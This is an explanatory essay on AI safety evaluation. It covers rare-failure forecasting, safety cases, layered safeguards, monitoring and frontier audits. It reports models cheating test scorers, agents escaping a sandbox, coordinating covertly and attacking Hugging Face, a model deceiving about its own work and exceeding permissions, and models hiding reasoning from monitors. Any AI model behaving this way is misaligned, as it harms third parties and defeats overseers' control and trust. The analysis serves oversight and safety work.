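Models do not always behave better when they recognise a test. METR's August 2026 investigation found that the agents that attacked Hugging Face seemed to be trying mainly to learn how their evaluation's scorer worked. Models also cheat on tests, for instance by exploiting a scoring fault to get credit for work they have not done, and testers have to decide how to count these cases.

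METR's measurements of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, show how much that decision can matter. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it put GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon at 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model had cheated. The highest figure is about 25 times the lowest, though only the scoring differed. METR did not regard these figures as robust.

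Each way of scoring can be reasonable. Someone who wants to know whether the model can do honest work should count cheating as failure, while those worried about dangerous capabilities might prefer to exclude those runs, since a model that took a shortcut may also have been able to do the task properly. If a safety framework had a threshold of 40 hours, the scoring rule alone would determine whether the model had crossed it. Developers can deal with this by choosing the rule before they see the results and also publishing the figures the other rules produce.

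### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

Counting only failures ignores how close a model came to answering the dangerous requests it refused. A language model chooses its words at random according to probabilities it calculates, so it can refuse a request a thousand times and answer it the next time. Researchers can often measure how likely an answer was without waiting for one to appear.

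In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predicted failures in deployments far larger than their tests. They estimated the probability that each test request would produce the harmful behaviour. A few requests are much more likely to produce it than the rest, and the highest probability among 100,000 requests will usually be greater than the highest among 1,000. They used extreme value theory, which engineers also use to predict floods, to estimate how this maximum grows with the number of requests.

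A developer can give each request a score of −log(−log p), where p is the request's probability of harm. The score rises as p rises. The developer then plots the ten highest scores in the test against the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high. If the points lie close to a straight line, the developer extends the line to rarer and more dangerous requests. In the invented example below, the developer has measured the first two rows.

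| Number of requests | Chance of harm from the most dangerous one |
|---|---|
| 100 | One in 100 million |
| 1,000 | One in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | One in 100 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | One in 10 (forecast) |

In this example, each tenfold increase in requests halves the number of zeros. A developer who sent each of the 1,000 requests once would almost certainly see no failure, and the rule of three would put the average failure rate below 3 in 1,000. That bound is correct, but by the forecast, a deployment of 100,000 requests will probably include one that causes a failure about one time in ten, and an attacker who found it could soon get an answer by repeating it.

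Jones and colleagues tested the method on models from Anthropic, where most of them work. They generated 100,000 requests for help with each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, then used between 100 and 1,000 of them to predict the risk from the most dangerous of 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72 per cent of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. The forecast was too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the requests.

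In most of these experiments, researchers defined the harmful behaviour as producing one particular sentence, because they could calculate its probability directly. In a smaller experiment, they sampled complete answers and looked for a revealing keyword. In 75 per cent of cases, they correctly forecast whether the most dangerous request would succeed more than half the time. They also forecast how often different instructions would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers, but only in multiple-choice questions, which may not reflect what an agent would do.

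A forecast that is usually within a factor of ten is very useful as a warning. A developer can use it to learn that a dangerous request probably exists before anyone has found it, and so has time to strengthen the safeguards. But a guarantee needs an upper bound, and the method doesn't provide one because its estimates are too low a third of the time. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most a factor of about 1,000, while popular models receive billions of requests a day. They also assumed that real requests come from the same source as the test requests, though they acknowledge that real attackers adapt. The method would also miss a failure with a precise trigger, because the test requests would show no sign of it.

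Other researchers try to measure very small probabilities directly. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that a million random samples will almost always show no failures whether the true probability is one in 10 billion or one in 100 billion billion. One solution is importance sampling, in which researchers choose inputs that are more likely to cause the failure and then correct for that choice. If a kind of request makes up one in a million of all requests but half of the sample, each failure it produces counts for proportionally less. The method works only if the researchers guess correctly which inputs are likely to cause failures. Jones and colleagues suggest using it to make their own forecasts more efficient.

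Another method breaks a rare event into a series of less rare ones. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) estimates the chance that a certain word, or piece of a word, will be the model's first choice. It defines a ladder of scores that bring the model closer and closer to that choice, estimates the chance of climbing from each level to the next, and multiplies. With nine levels and a one in ten chance at each, the result is

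(1 ÷ 10)⁹ = 10⁻⁹

A few thousand samples per level may then replace several billion. But errors also multiply, so if each of the nine estimates were 20 per cent too low, the final estimate would be less than a seventh of the true value. The paper covers probabilities from one in 100,000 to one in a billion, and proposes a way to score the estimates that accounts for the different consequences of missed dangers and false alarms.

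These are the probabilities that a safety guarantee would need, but they concern a single word. An agent could cause a catastrophe through a thousand steps that each look harmless, so no word or sentence is equivalent to one.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) works with harmful answers more generally. If F is the share of requests whose risk is below some level, the chance that at least one of n new requests will exceed it is

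1 − Fⁿ

If one request in 10,000 exceeds the level, for example, a deployment of 10,000 requests has a 63 per cent chance of including at least one such request. The researchers had 7,725 requests, made up of 309 questions with 25 wordings each. They used about 2,300 to estimate the risk and about 5,400 to check the forecast. The second set was therefore only a little more than twice the size of the first, a much smaller increase than from any test to a worldwide release.

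### Refuting and ranking

Leading models now fail often enough in tests that most of these methods are unnecessary. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested an early version of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, in a simulated network, with the classifiers OpenAI uses to block dangerous cyber requests switched off. As The Next Web reports in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model went outside its assigned task in 29.2 per cent of runs and completed a supply-chain attack on targets it had no permission to touch. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3 per cent.

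| Measure | Rate |
|---|---|
| Limit for one failure condition in an aircraft | One in a billion per flight hour |
| Russell's limit for human extinction | One in 100 million per year |
| Successful attacks on model safeguards within ten tries | About half |
| Out-of-scope attacks by Astra in AISI's simulation | 29.2% of runs |
| Out-of-scope attacks by GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% of runs |

Nobody can simply divide one of these rates by another, because a simulated attack is not a catastrophe and customers do not receive Astra without its filters. But suppose a developer wanted to show that its filters and other safeguards reduced such attacks to one in a million runs. Starting from 29.2 per cent, the safeguards would have to stop all but about one in 300,000 attacks, and the developer would need about three million runs without such an attack to support the claim by testing alone.

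Testing works well for common failures, as the same result shows. If a model misbehaves in 29.2 per cent of runs, nine runs give a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. One clear case refutes the claim that the model always stays within its task. About fifty runs of each model would usually be enough to tell a rate of 29.2 per cent from one of 6.3 per cent, but telling one in a million from two in a million would take tens of millions of runs.

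People who defend testing can therefore accept everything Butler and Finelli proved. A developer that cannot certify its model can still use tests to reject it, find out which of two versions is worse, or check whether a new safeguard helps. These decisions come up far more often than decisions about whether the risk is below one in a billion. Rankings can mislead, though, because a model that recognises tests more often than another may look safer by hiding more unsafe behaviour. A ranking is more trustworthy if it stays the same when developers change the scenarios and the scoring.

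Testing can certify modest reliability, and engineers have designed systems whose software needs no more than that. Littlewood and Strigini cite British guidance from the early 1990s under which designers of nuclear plants could not assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. About 30,000 demands handled without failure would support that figure, provided they resembled real emergencies. If a plant had to be safer than that, equipment that did not depend on the software had to provide the rest of the protection.

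## Safety cases and layered safeguards

Like the designers of nuclear plants, developers of general agents cannot base a claim of safety on testing alone. They have to combine tests, proofs and other safeguards in a single argument, called a safety case.

### How a safety case works

A safety case consists of claims, evidence and arguments. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* defines a claim as a statement that is true or false, and evidence as something that establishes facts, such as a test result. An argument is the rule that leads from the evidence to the claim. Suppose a developer claims that its model cannot break into a well-defended company network, because the model failed to break into any of 50 test networks. The argument must be that the test networks were no harder than real ones, and that the testers gave the model tools as good as an attacker's.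 If either is false, the claim is unsupported, even though the test results are accurate.

People writing a safety case easily forget the argument that links the evidence to the claim. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) points to a published template that goes directly from evidence to the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack".

A case also needs an objective, which specifies how safe the system must be, and a scope, which covers who may use it and with what safeguards. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains these parts. In their account, everyone treats the system as unsafe until the case persuades them otherwise. The case must also concern outcomes, so showing that the developer followed a standard or ran the best available tests is not enough. A developer that relies on the capability thresholds in its safety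 framework must explain why a model below them poses an acceptable risk.

A reviewer can challenge a safety case on several grounds. The evidence may be false, for instance because an automatic judge marked failures as passes. It may be true but irrelevant to the claim. The sub-claims may all be true but leave out a hazard, so the top claim doesn't follow from them. The model, its users or its safeguards may also have changed since the developer wrote the case.

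### A small case for a frontier model

Suppose a developer wants to offer a new model for a year to anyone with a free online account. Filters block dangerous requests, and an automatic monitor reports suspicious activity to staff. The top claim of the safety case, taken from an example by Buhl and colleagues, is that the model has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. Developers usually support such a claim in three ways.

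| Sub-claim | Argument | Evidence | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the capability | If experts cannot get dangerous help from it, attackers cannot either | Capability tests, with a margin for better tools and prompts | The experts had two weeks, and attackers have a year |
| The safeguards hold | Filters and monitors stop dangerous uses before they do harm | Attempts by hired testers to get past them | Attackers adapt, and one flaw may defeat several safeguards |
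| The model is trustworthy | A model that behaves well in varied tests will behave well in use | Behavioural tests, and experience with earlier models | The model may recognise the tests |

Buhl and colleagues chose the figure of one in ten million only as an illustration, and evidence of this kind could not establish it through any single row. Suppose a reviewer is 99 per cent sure that the model lacks the capability. To meet the limit, the developer must then show that if the model does have the capability, the rest of the case keeps the risk below one in 100,000 per year:

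0.01 × 0.00001 = 0.0000001

As models improve, the first claim developers can no longer make is that a model lacks dangerous capabilities. They usually find this out when the model starts to pass tests for those capabilities. Buhl and colleagues expected safety cases for more dangerous systems to rest instead on safeguards or on the model's own good behaviour. But a more capable model can also search for holes in a sandbox or help users word requests that pass the filters. The safety case for a model that could defeat its safeguards therefore depends on the claim that it will not do so.

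The weakest step in the safety case is the claim that the model is trustworthy, because a more capable model is also better at recognising tests. Its test results could improve even if it were no longer trustworthy.

Bad results are still informative. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the company's explanation that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. A safety case for this model would have failed in the third row.

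### Cases written to confirm safety

Britain introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues. Other industries mostly relied on design rules until a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Critics then argued that companies could follow every rule without asking what else might go wrong. After a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain required offshore operators to write safety cases as well. Buhl and colleagues report that most practitioners consider safety cases effective, but that there is little empirical evidence that they are.

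The most notorious failure of a safety case involved the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft. In September 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably leaked onto a hot air duct. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case for the aircraft only a few years earlier that was meant to identify such hazards.

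Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the people responsible had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because the type had flown successfully for 30 years. They treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm what they already believed. When BAE Systems presented the work as finished, about 40 per cent of the hazards were still open and another 30 per cent were unclassified.

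The aircraft's 30 years of flying provided far more evidence of safety than any AI developer has, but a rare combination of a leak and a hot surface can easily go 30 years without occurring. A developer who concludes that its next model is safe because its last ten caused no catastrophe is making the same inference from a shorter record.

Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", so that their authors would look for danger instead of arguing for safety. Feakins and colleagues note that the Ministry of Defence later reviewed and rejected risk cases. They also complain that some AI researchers now recommend writing a risk case alongside the safety case, although Haddon-Cave meant the risk case to replace it.

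Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has a similar worry about safety cases for AI. As Feakins and colleagues describe his view, safety cases make people reason worse, and developers should focus on collecting evidence instead. This is the best argument for risk reports like those Anthropic now publishes, because developers who conclude that the risk is high can still complete a risk report, but not a safety case.

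Feakins and colleagues reply that safety engineers use a safety case precisely to collect evidence about risk throughout a system's development. They agree that AI developers could fall into "paper safety", their term for a case that merely rubber-stamps a decision. Their reply describes the best engineering practice fairly, but experienced engineers also produced the Nimrod's safety case. The drawback of a risk report is that it need not set a limit the model has to meet. A developer could avoid both problems by setting the limit first, then having people with no stake in the release write the report.

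### What AI safety cases leave out

Feakins and colleagues mainly object that most published safety cases for AI begin when the model is finished. The developer tests the model, finds nothing bad enough to stop the release, and bases its safety argument on those results. Aircraft makers also test their products, but an aircraft is safe mainly because of decisions engineers made while designing it. An AI developer could similarly record what it left out of the training data to limit the model's knowledge of weapons, or whether it considered, before adopting a new design, that the model's reasoning might become harder to read.

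They also object to the view that evidence about a company's training and culture matters only for weak systems. They think it matters more for capable ones, because outsiders understand those less. AI researchers recommend safety cases because these have worked in aviation and nuclear power. They also argue that this record doesn't support the recommendation unless the researchers adopt the methods that made safety cases work there.

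Some of those methods are hard to adopt, however. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* explains that aircraft engineers decide what a system should do and then build it, while AI developers discover many of a model's capabilities after training. Many tasks have no agreed right answer to test against, so a developer can argue only that its system is no worse than an existing one, which may never have been certified either. If a company builds a product on somebody else's model, that model may also change without notice after the company writes its safety case.

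Those difficulties affect what a developer can predict about a model, but the developer can still record its own decisions and the reasons for them. Much of what Feakins and colleagues ask for is this kind of record.

### OpenAI's cases for training runs

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for what it does. Ideally, these documents would be full safety cases. OpenAI called that "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged how hard it would be to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

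The guidelines cover the training of the model's behaviour, its containment and its monitoring. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, they also include several checks on the people who write the case:

- Another member of the team writes a dissenting report, which looks for holes in the case and gives its own assessment of the risk. The training team has to respond.
- The head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.
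- Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.
- If a new problem, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the case, OpenAI starts a prepared plan to pause every affected run.

The dissenting report directly addresses what went wrong with the Nimrod, since it gives somebody the task of proving the safety case wrong. It will work only if the dissenter has enough time and can safely annoy senior colleagues. The three vetoes add less protection than three independent checks would, because all three managers work for the same company and read the same document, so they could all miss a hazard that it leaves out. thezvi would like the board and members of the technical staff to have vetoes too, so that the decision does not rest with one level of management.

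thezvi welcomes the list but doubts that a developer who did everything on it would have a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. One of his worries is its reliance on enumerating risks, which leaves out those nobody has thought of. He also wants OpenAI to count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even when a safeguard stops it or the model gives up. OpenAI should adopt this suggestion. Attempts are more common than disasters, so they provide far more data, and a safeguard that keeps stopping them is under more strain than a record of zero accidents would reveal.

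The guidelines also had a gap, the reverse of the one Feakins and colleagues had criticised. They applied to reinforcement learning but not to use of the finished model, inside or outside the company, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. By November OpenAI was describing a wider system. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release to others, and requires a safety review before each move to the next stage. OpenAI lists safety cases among the company's new processes and admits that the new requirements slow its releases.

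OpenAI also uses a central service that must give permission before a model in its research systems can produce an answer, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. Any task in which the model acts as an agent needs an approved safety justification. Researchers therefore can't skip the justification, but the service can't check whether it is sound.

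### When layers fail together

OpenAI describes its safeguards as defence in depth, meaning that if one layer of protection fails, others can prevent the harm or raise an alarm. In August 2026 it named three layers: monitoring, alignment training and security. If a sandbox and a monitor each fail one time in a thousand, and their failures are independent, both fail only one time in a million, as with the two redundant hazard detectors described earlier.

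Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's failures have a common cause, which defeats the other layer as well. The shared cause alone defeats both layers one time in 10,000, and the total is

(0.1 × 0.001) + (0.9 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.0001

That is a hundred times the figure for independent layers, and almost all of it comes from the shared cause. The table adds a third layer with the same failure rate, on the assumption that the shared cause defeats all three.

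| Share of failures with a common cause | Both of two layers fail | All of three layers fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion |
| One in 1,000 | 2 in a million | 1 in a million |
| One in 100 | 11 in a million | 10 in a million |
| One in 10 | 101 in a million | 100 in a million |

The third layer makes the system a thousand times safer if failures are independent, but makes almost no difference if a tenth of the failures share a cause. If some failures share a cause, the developer should look for it before adding layers.

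Testing each layer separately won't show how often they fail together. To show by testing alone that two layers fail together less than once in a million trials, the developer would need to test both at once about three million times without a joint failure. Multiplying their separate failure rates requires fewer trials, but it assumes that the layers fail independently, which is what the developer needs to establish.

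Layers can also fail together without any shared flaw, because their developer has misjudged the model. Suppose there is a 99 per cent chance that the model is about as capable as its developer believes, in which case each layer fails one time in a thousand. There is a 1 per cent chance that the model is much more capable, and then each layer fails one time in ten. Even if the layers fail independently in both cases, the chance that both fail is

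(0.99 × 0.001²) + (0.01 × 0.1²) ≈ 0.0001

or about one in 10,000 again. Nearly all the risk comes from the unlikely case. A developer who took each layer's average failure rate, about one in 500, and squared it would get about one in 250,000, which is too low by a factor of 25. The rows of the small safety case above are connected in the same way, since a model that is better at hiding its abilities may also be better at getting round safeguards and at passing tests of its behaviour.

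Nuclear engineers try to limit such connections by using different kinds of equipment for the same job and keeping them physically apart. David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI publishes with its models, argued after leaving the company that AI developers have nothing like this redundancy. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* reports his view that developers need enough redundancy to prevent an inevitable human error from leading to disaster.

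### The Hugging Face incident

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a test of their hacking abilities inside a sandbox, which OpenAI relied on to keep them off the open internet. OpenAI also had a monitoring system, but *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company had concentrated monitoring on frontier training runs and on models its own employees were using, because it considered those the riskiest. It did not monitor every run in which a model could use tools, and when the sandbox failed, there was no effective second layer of protection.

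The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. METR's investigation in August found that another barrier had failed. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. A safety case that treated isolation from the internet and isolation between agents as independent protections would have been badly wrong. One incident cannot establish how often such barriers fail together, but it shows that a developer cannot simply assume they are independent.

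OpenAI then stopped running its frontier models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, and let each kind of work resume only after checking it. It strengthened the sandboxes and redesigned the network so that taking over one component would not be enough for an attacker to reach the internet. It also extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and tests in which its more capable models use tools. It estimated that the monitoring took about 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models.

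OpenAI later replayed the records of the July incident through the new monitors. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face, which would have given staff plenty of time to intervene. But OpenAI knew about this attack when it built the monitors, so the replay is a much easier test than a new kind of attack. Agents that knew about the monitors might also have behaved differently.

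A better test came on 20 September, when a model in training exploited a configuration mistake to gain limited internet access. The second layer worked this time, as the monitors raised an alarm within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, while the training run was still going. But the first layer had failed again, only ten weeks after the July attack and after weeks of work to strengthen it. OpenAI's redesign was meant to stop a model from escaping by taking over a single component, but a mistake in setting up the barrier is a different kind of fault. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, the company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

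OpenAI concluded in November that it should not rely on sandboxing alone. It now trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out. During training, when OpenAI is less sure of a model's behaviour, it depends mainly on sandboxing and monitoring. Once employees or customers are using the model, OpenAI depends more on the model's alignment and on controls in the surrounding system.

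The central service that gives models permission to answer can also stop them within 35 seconds of somebody deciding to. If the service breaks down or comes under attack, it blocks all requests until it recovers. The Insider reported that this already applied to research on frontier models and would soon apply to the rest. This is a good design because a failure of this layer stops the work instead of leaving it unprotected. But a person or a monitor still has to notice the problem first. OpenAI's August rules allowed up to 30 minutes to raise an alert after the monitors picked up a concern, and another 30 for staff to rule out a false alarm before pausing the work. In that hour, a thousand agents each taking one action a second would take 3.6 million actions. An hour's delay was short enough for an attack that took more than a day, but it would be too long for harm that is complete in minutes.

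### When monitors can no longer read the reasoning

The monitors are themselves AI models, and they work in stages. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to other models, which examine its written reasoning and its actions. More stages do not necessarily mean more layers of protection. If the later stages see only what the detectors pass on, they can dismiss false alarms but cannot catch what the detectors missed. With two stages that each recognise 99 per cent of real problems, the system catches about 98 per cent of them:

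0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.98

Two monitors that each watched everything, and failed independently, would catch 99.99 per cent.

The later stages also depend on what the model writes. OpenAI calls a model monitorable to the extent that monitors can reliably detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from its reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that cheats without mentioning it. If an automatic grader penalises bad intentions in the reasoning during training, the model may learn to stop writing them down while continuing to act on them. OpenAI's September guidelines therefore advise developers to keep the reasoning hidden from automatic graders.

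OpenAI has found that its models become harder to monitor as they grow more capable, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The company has proposed that developers agree on capability limits and show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each one. It wants the criteria for the first limit to focus on whether people can still monitor the models.

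A decline in monitorability could cause several parts of a safety case to fail together. Monitors use a model's reasoning to detect an attack in progress. Testers use it to find out whether the model recognised a test, and therefore how far to trust its good behaviour. Investigators use it afterwards to work out what the model was trying to do. If Astra or a successor stopped writing down the reasoning that mattered, there would be fewer alarms and the test results would look better, and the developer might take both as signs of improvement.

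A barrier that cuts a research cluster off from the internet would still work, as would records of the model's actions, because neither depends on what the model writes. Detectors that inspect internal activity may also keep working, although they come from the same company as the model. OpenAI also expects AI models to do most of its security work before long, including defence against other models. If the monitoring models have the same blind spots as the models they monitor, adding more of them will help little.

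OpenAI has agreed to let outsiders examine this part of its argument. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that a team of six from Apollo Research will work inside the company for four months and assess four claims about whether its models could secretly work against it. One claim is that the reasoning behind any such attempt would be detectable. If Apollo finds that it wouldn't be, OpenAI will have to weaken its claims about both monitoring and the model's trustworthiness.

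## How self-certification and independent audit compare

Developers self-certify most of the claims in their safety frameworks, meaning that they judge for themselves whether they have met their own standards. Apollo's work at OpenAI is an exception. In an independent audit, an outside party with access to non-public information verifies the developer's claims. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system of such audits for the leading developers.

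| Question | Self-certification | Independent audit as Brundage and colleagues propose it |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard? | The developer | Laws, industry practice and the developer's own policies; the auditor chooses how to test |
| Who sees the evidence? | The developer's staff, and the public where the company allows it | The auditor too, in more depth at higher levels of assurance |
| Who pays? | The developer | The developer at first, but never for a particular result |
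| Who can publish? | The developer | The board gets the full report, and the public gets a summary that the auditor confirms is fair |
| What follows from a bad finding? | Whatever the developer decides | The auditor recommends remedies; penalties depend on regulators, customers, investors or insurers |

### The case for self-certification

A developer's own staff know how they trained a model and which tests it nearly failed. They can start testing a new version at once, while an outsider must first negotiate access and learn how the system works. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, describes outside assessment as a complement to this internal work. It also notes that few organisations can do such assessments rigorously and securely.

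Independent audits can also expose secrets. Every outsider who can copy a model's weights might leak them, and an auditor who serves several developers could carry secrets from one to another. Many of the best-qualified people also own shares in the companies they would examine. Brundage and colleagues would bar them from leading those audits but let them contribute if they disclose their shares, because excluding them altogether might leave too few experts.

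Under self-certification, the people who decide whether the evidence is good enough work for a company that loses money and falls behind its rivals if it isn't. This conflict of interest can affect decisions even when everyone is honest. When a test result is ambiguous, the company's managers choose between a reading that allows the release and one that requires months of work. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or approve a release early. They also cite research on groupthink, in which members of a close team keep their doubts to themselves.

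An outside auditor still has a conflict of interest if it depends on the developer's fees. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting failures at Enron and Wirecard as warnings about auditors that depend on a few large clients. Other industries often treat a client as a threat to an audit firm's independence once that client supplies 10 or 15 per cent of the firm's fees. A firm that earned the same from each client would need at least seven clients to stay under 15 per cent, and there are not many leading AI developers. Several of the paper's authors, including three from METR, work for organisations that assess AI systems, so their employers could gain work if developers adopted the proposal.

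### What auditors would examine

Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended AI behaviour, theft of or tampering with models and data, and harms from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence. They leave out broader effects on society, such as the gradual loss of skills.

They also want auditors to examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one model can give a false picture of the rest. A company may use a riskier model internally than the one it sells. It may loosen a filter or add a tool after the auditors leave. Components that are safe separately may be dangerous together, as when a harmless chatbot gains the ability to run code for days. A company may also protect its public service but leave the servers that hold its models' weights exposed. An audit of OpenAI's public products in July 2026 would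 have missed the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they used an unreleased model in a test environment.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), because a three-week visit cannot justify the same confidence as years of inspection. The table gives the group's estimates from January 2026. They describe the costs as very uncertain, and their dates for the top two levels depend on significant investment.

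| Level | Time | Main access | Cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually a few weeks | Several versions of the model through its normal interface, with filters switched off if needed; its written reasoning; some internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Also the probabilities behind the model's words, samples of logs, records of computing use, safety cases, past incidents and staff from many departments | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
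| AAL-3, high | Several years, continuously | Also the weights of every model, and any system, process or decision | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Also tamper-evident records, inspection of hardware and visits at short notice | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, auditors can find obvious gaps in a company's documents and dangerous abilities that show up under standard tests, but they take most of what the company tells them on trust. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. This would be little evidence about other models or about what a more skilful tester might get this model to do.

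AAL-2 auditors gather enough direct evidence that their conclusions do not rely on the company's word. They repeat a sample of its tests, compare its written rules with what staff actually do, and check that the model they examine is the one customers use. They can catch carelessness or a company that reports only its best results, but they could still miss determined fraud or a problem in an area they did not sample.

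At AAL-3, auditors may look at anything. They follow major training runs and releases as they happen, and account for the company's computing power to detect large undisclosed runs. This should expose most concealment, but not a scheme that corrupts the monitoring equipment.

AAL-4 auditors assume the company is actively trying to deceive them. Several teams work separately, and staff can earn rewards for reporting hidden computers. Brundage and colleagues have in mind uses such as checking compliance with an agreement between the United States and China. A compromised hardware supplier or an unknown flaw in the cryptography could still defeat the audit.

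A high level of assurance does not mean low risk, because an AAL-4 auditor could conclude with great confidence that a company's safeguards are poor.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. They judged AAL-1 to be the highest level anyone had reached by January 2026. At that time, most outside testers had only the access of an ordinary customer, and assessments covered a single point in time and mostly concerned models rather than companies.

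### Confirming and testing

Auditors can use their access to check the developer's work, which the Frontier Model Forum calls "confirmation", or to do their own. To check the developer's work, an auditor might rerun a test, ask whether it measures the right thing, or examine the argument from the results to the decision. For example, a quiz about dangerous microbes may measure general knowledge of biology rather than the ability to make a weapon. Rerunning the quiz would confirm the score without revealing this problem. A review of the quiz's design could reveal it but miss a bug in the scoring software.

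In what the forum calls a "robustness" assessment, outsiders choose their own methods and might attack the safeguards in ways the developer never tried. This is better for finding dangers the developer overlooked, but the results are harder to compare with the developer's own. The third use of outsiders the forum lists is to supply expertise or extra staff for the developer's tests, which can be very useful but isn't a check on the developer.

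### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Economists have tested by experiment whether independence changes what auditors report. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many polluting factories must hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions. The rules were already strict on paper. Auditors needed recertification every two years, could serve a factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report. Yet factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of factory, cost around 40,000 to carry out, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

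Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator on a two-year trial at 473 plants. They left the system unchanged for about half, chosen at random, and made four changes for the others:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
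- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on their accuracy and ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

Under the old system, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported that a reading was within the legal limit, often just below it. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator, made the largest cuts.

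Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more truthfully under the new one. This suggests that incentives made the difference, and not a better class of auditor. Random checks are powerful because a dishonest auditor has to escape them every time. If an auditor faked the results at 15 plants and inspectors checked each with a probability of 20 per cent, the chance of at least one check would be

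1 − 0.8¹⁵ ≈ 0.96

The researchers introduced the four changes as a package, so the trial cannot show which mattered most. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries. But the trial is good evidence that an auditor whom the client chooses and pays can be independent in name only, and that better incentives can make auditors more independent.

AI developers could copy much of the Gujarat design. A common fund could pay auditors, someone other than the developer could assign them, and a second team could rerun a random fifth of the tests. Brundage and colleagues want progress by the end of 2026 on alternatives to developers paying auditors directly. But the inspectors in Gujarat could measure the true level of pollution by putting an instrument in the same chimney. No instrument measures the probability of an AI catastrophe, so a second team could verify a test score but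 not the conclusion about risk.

### An aircraft and a dam

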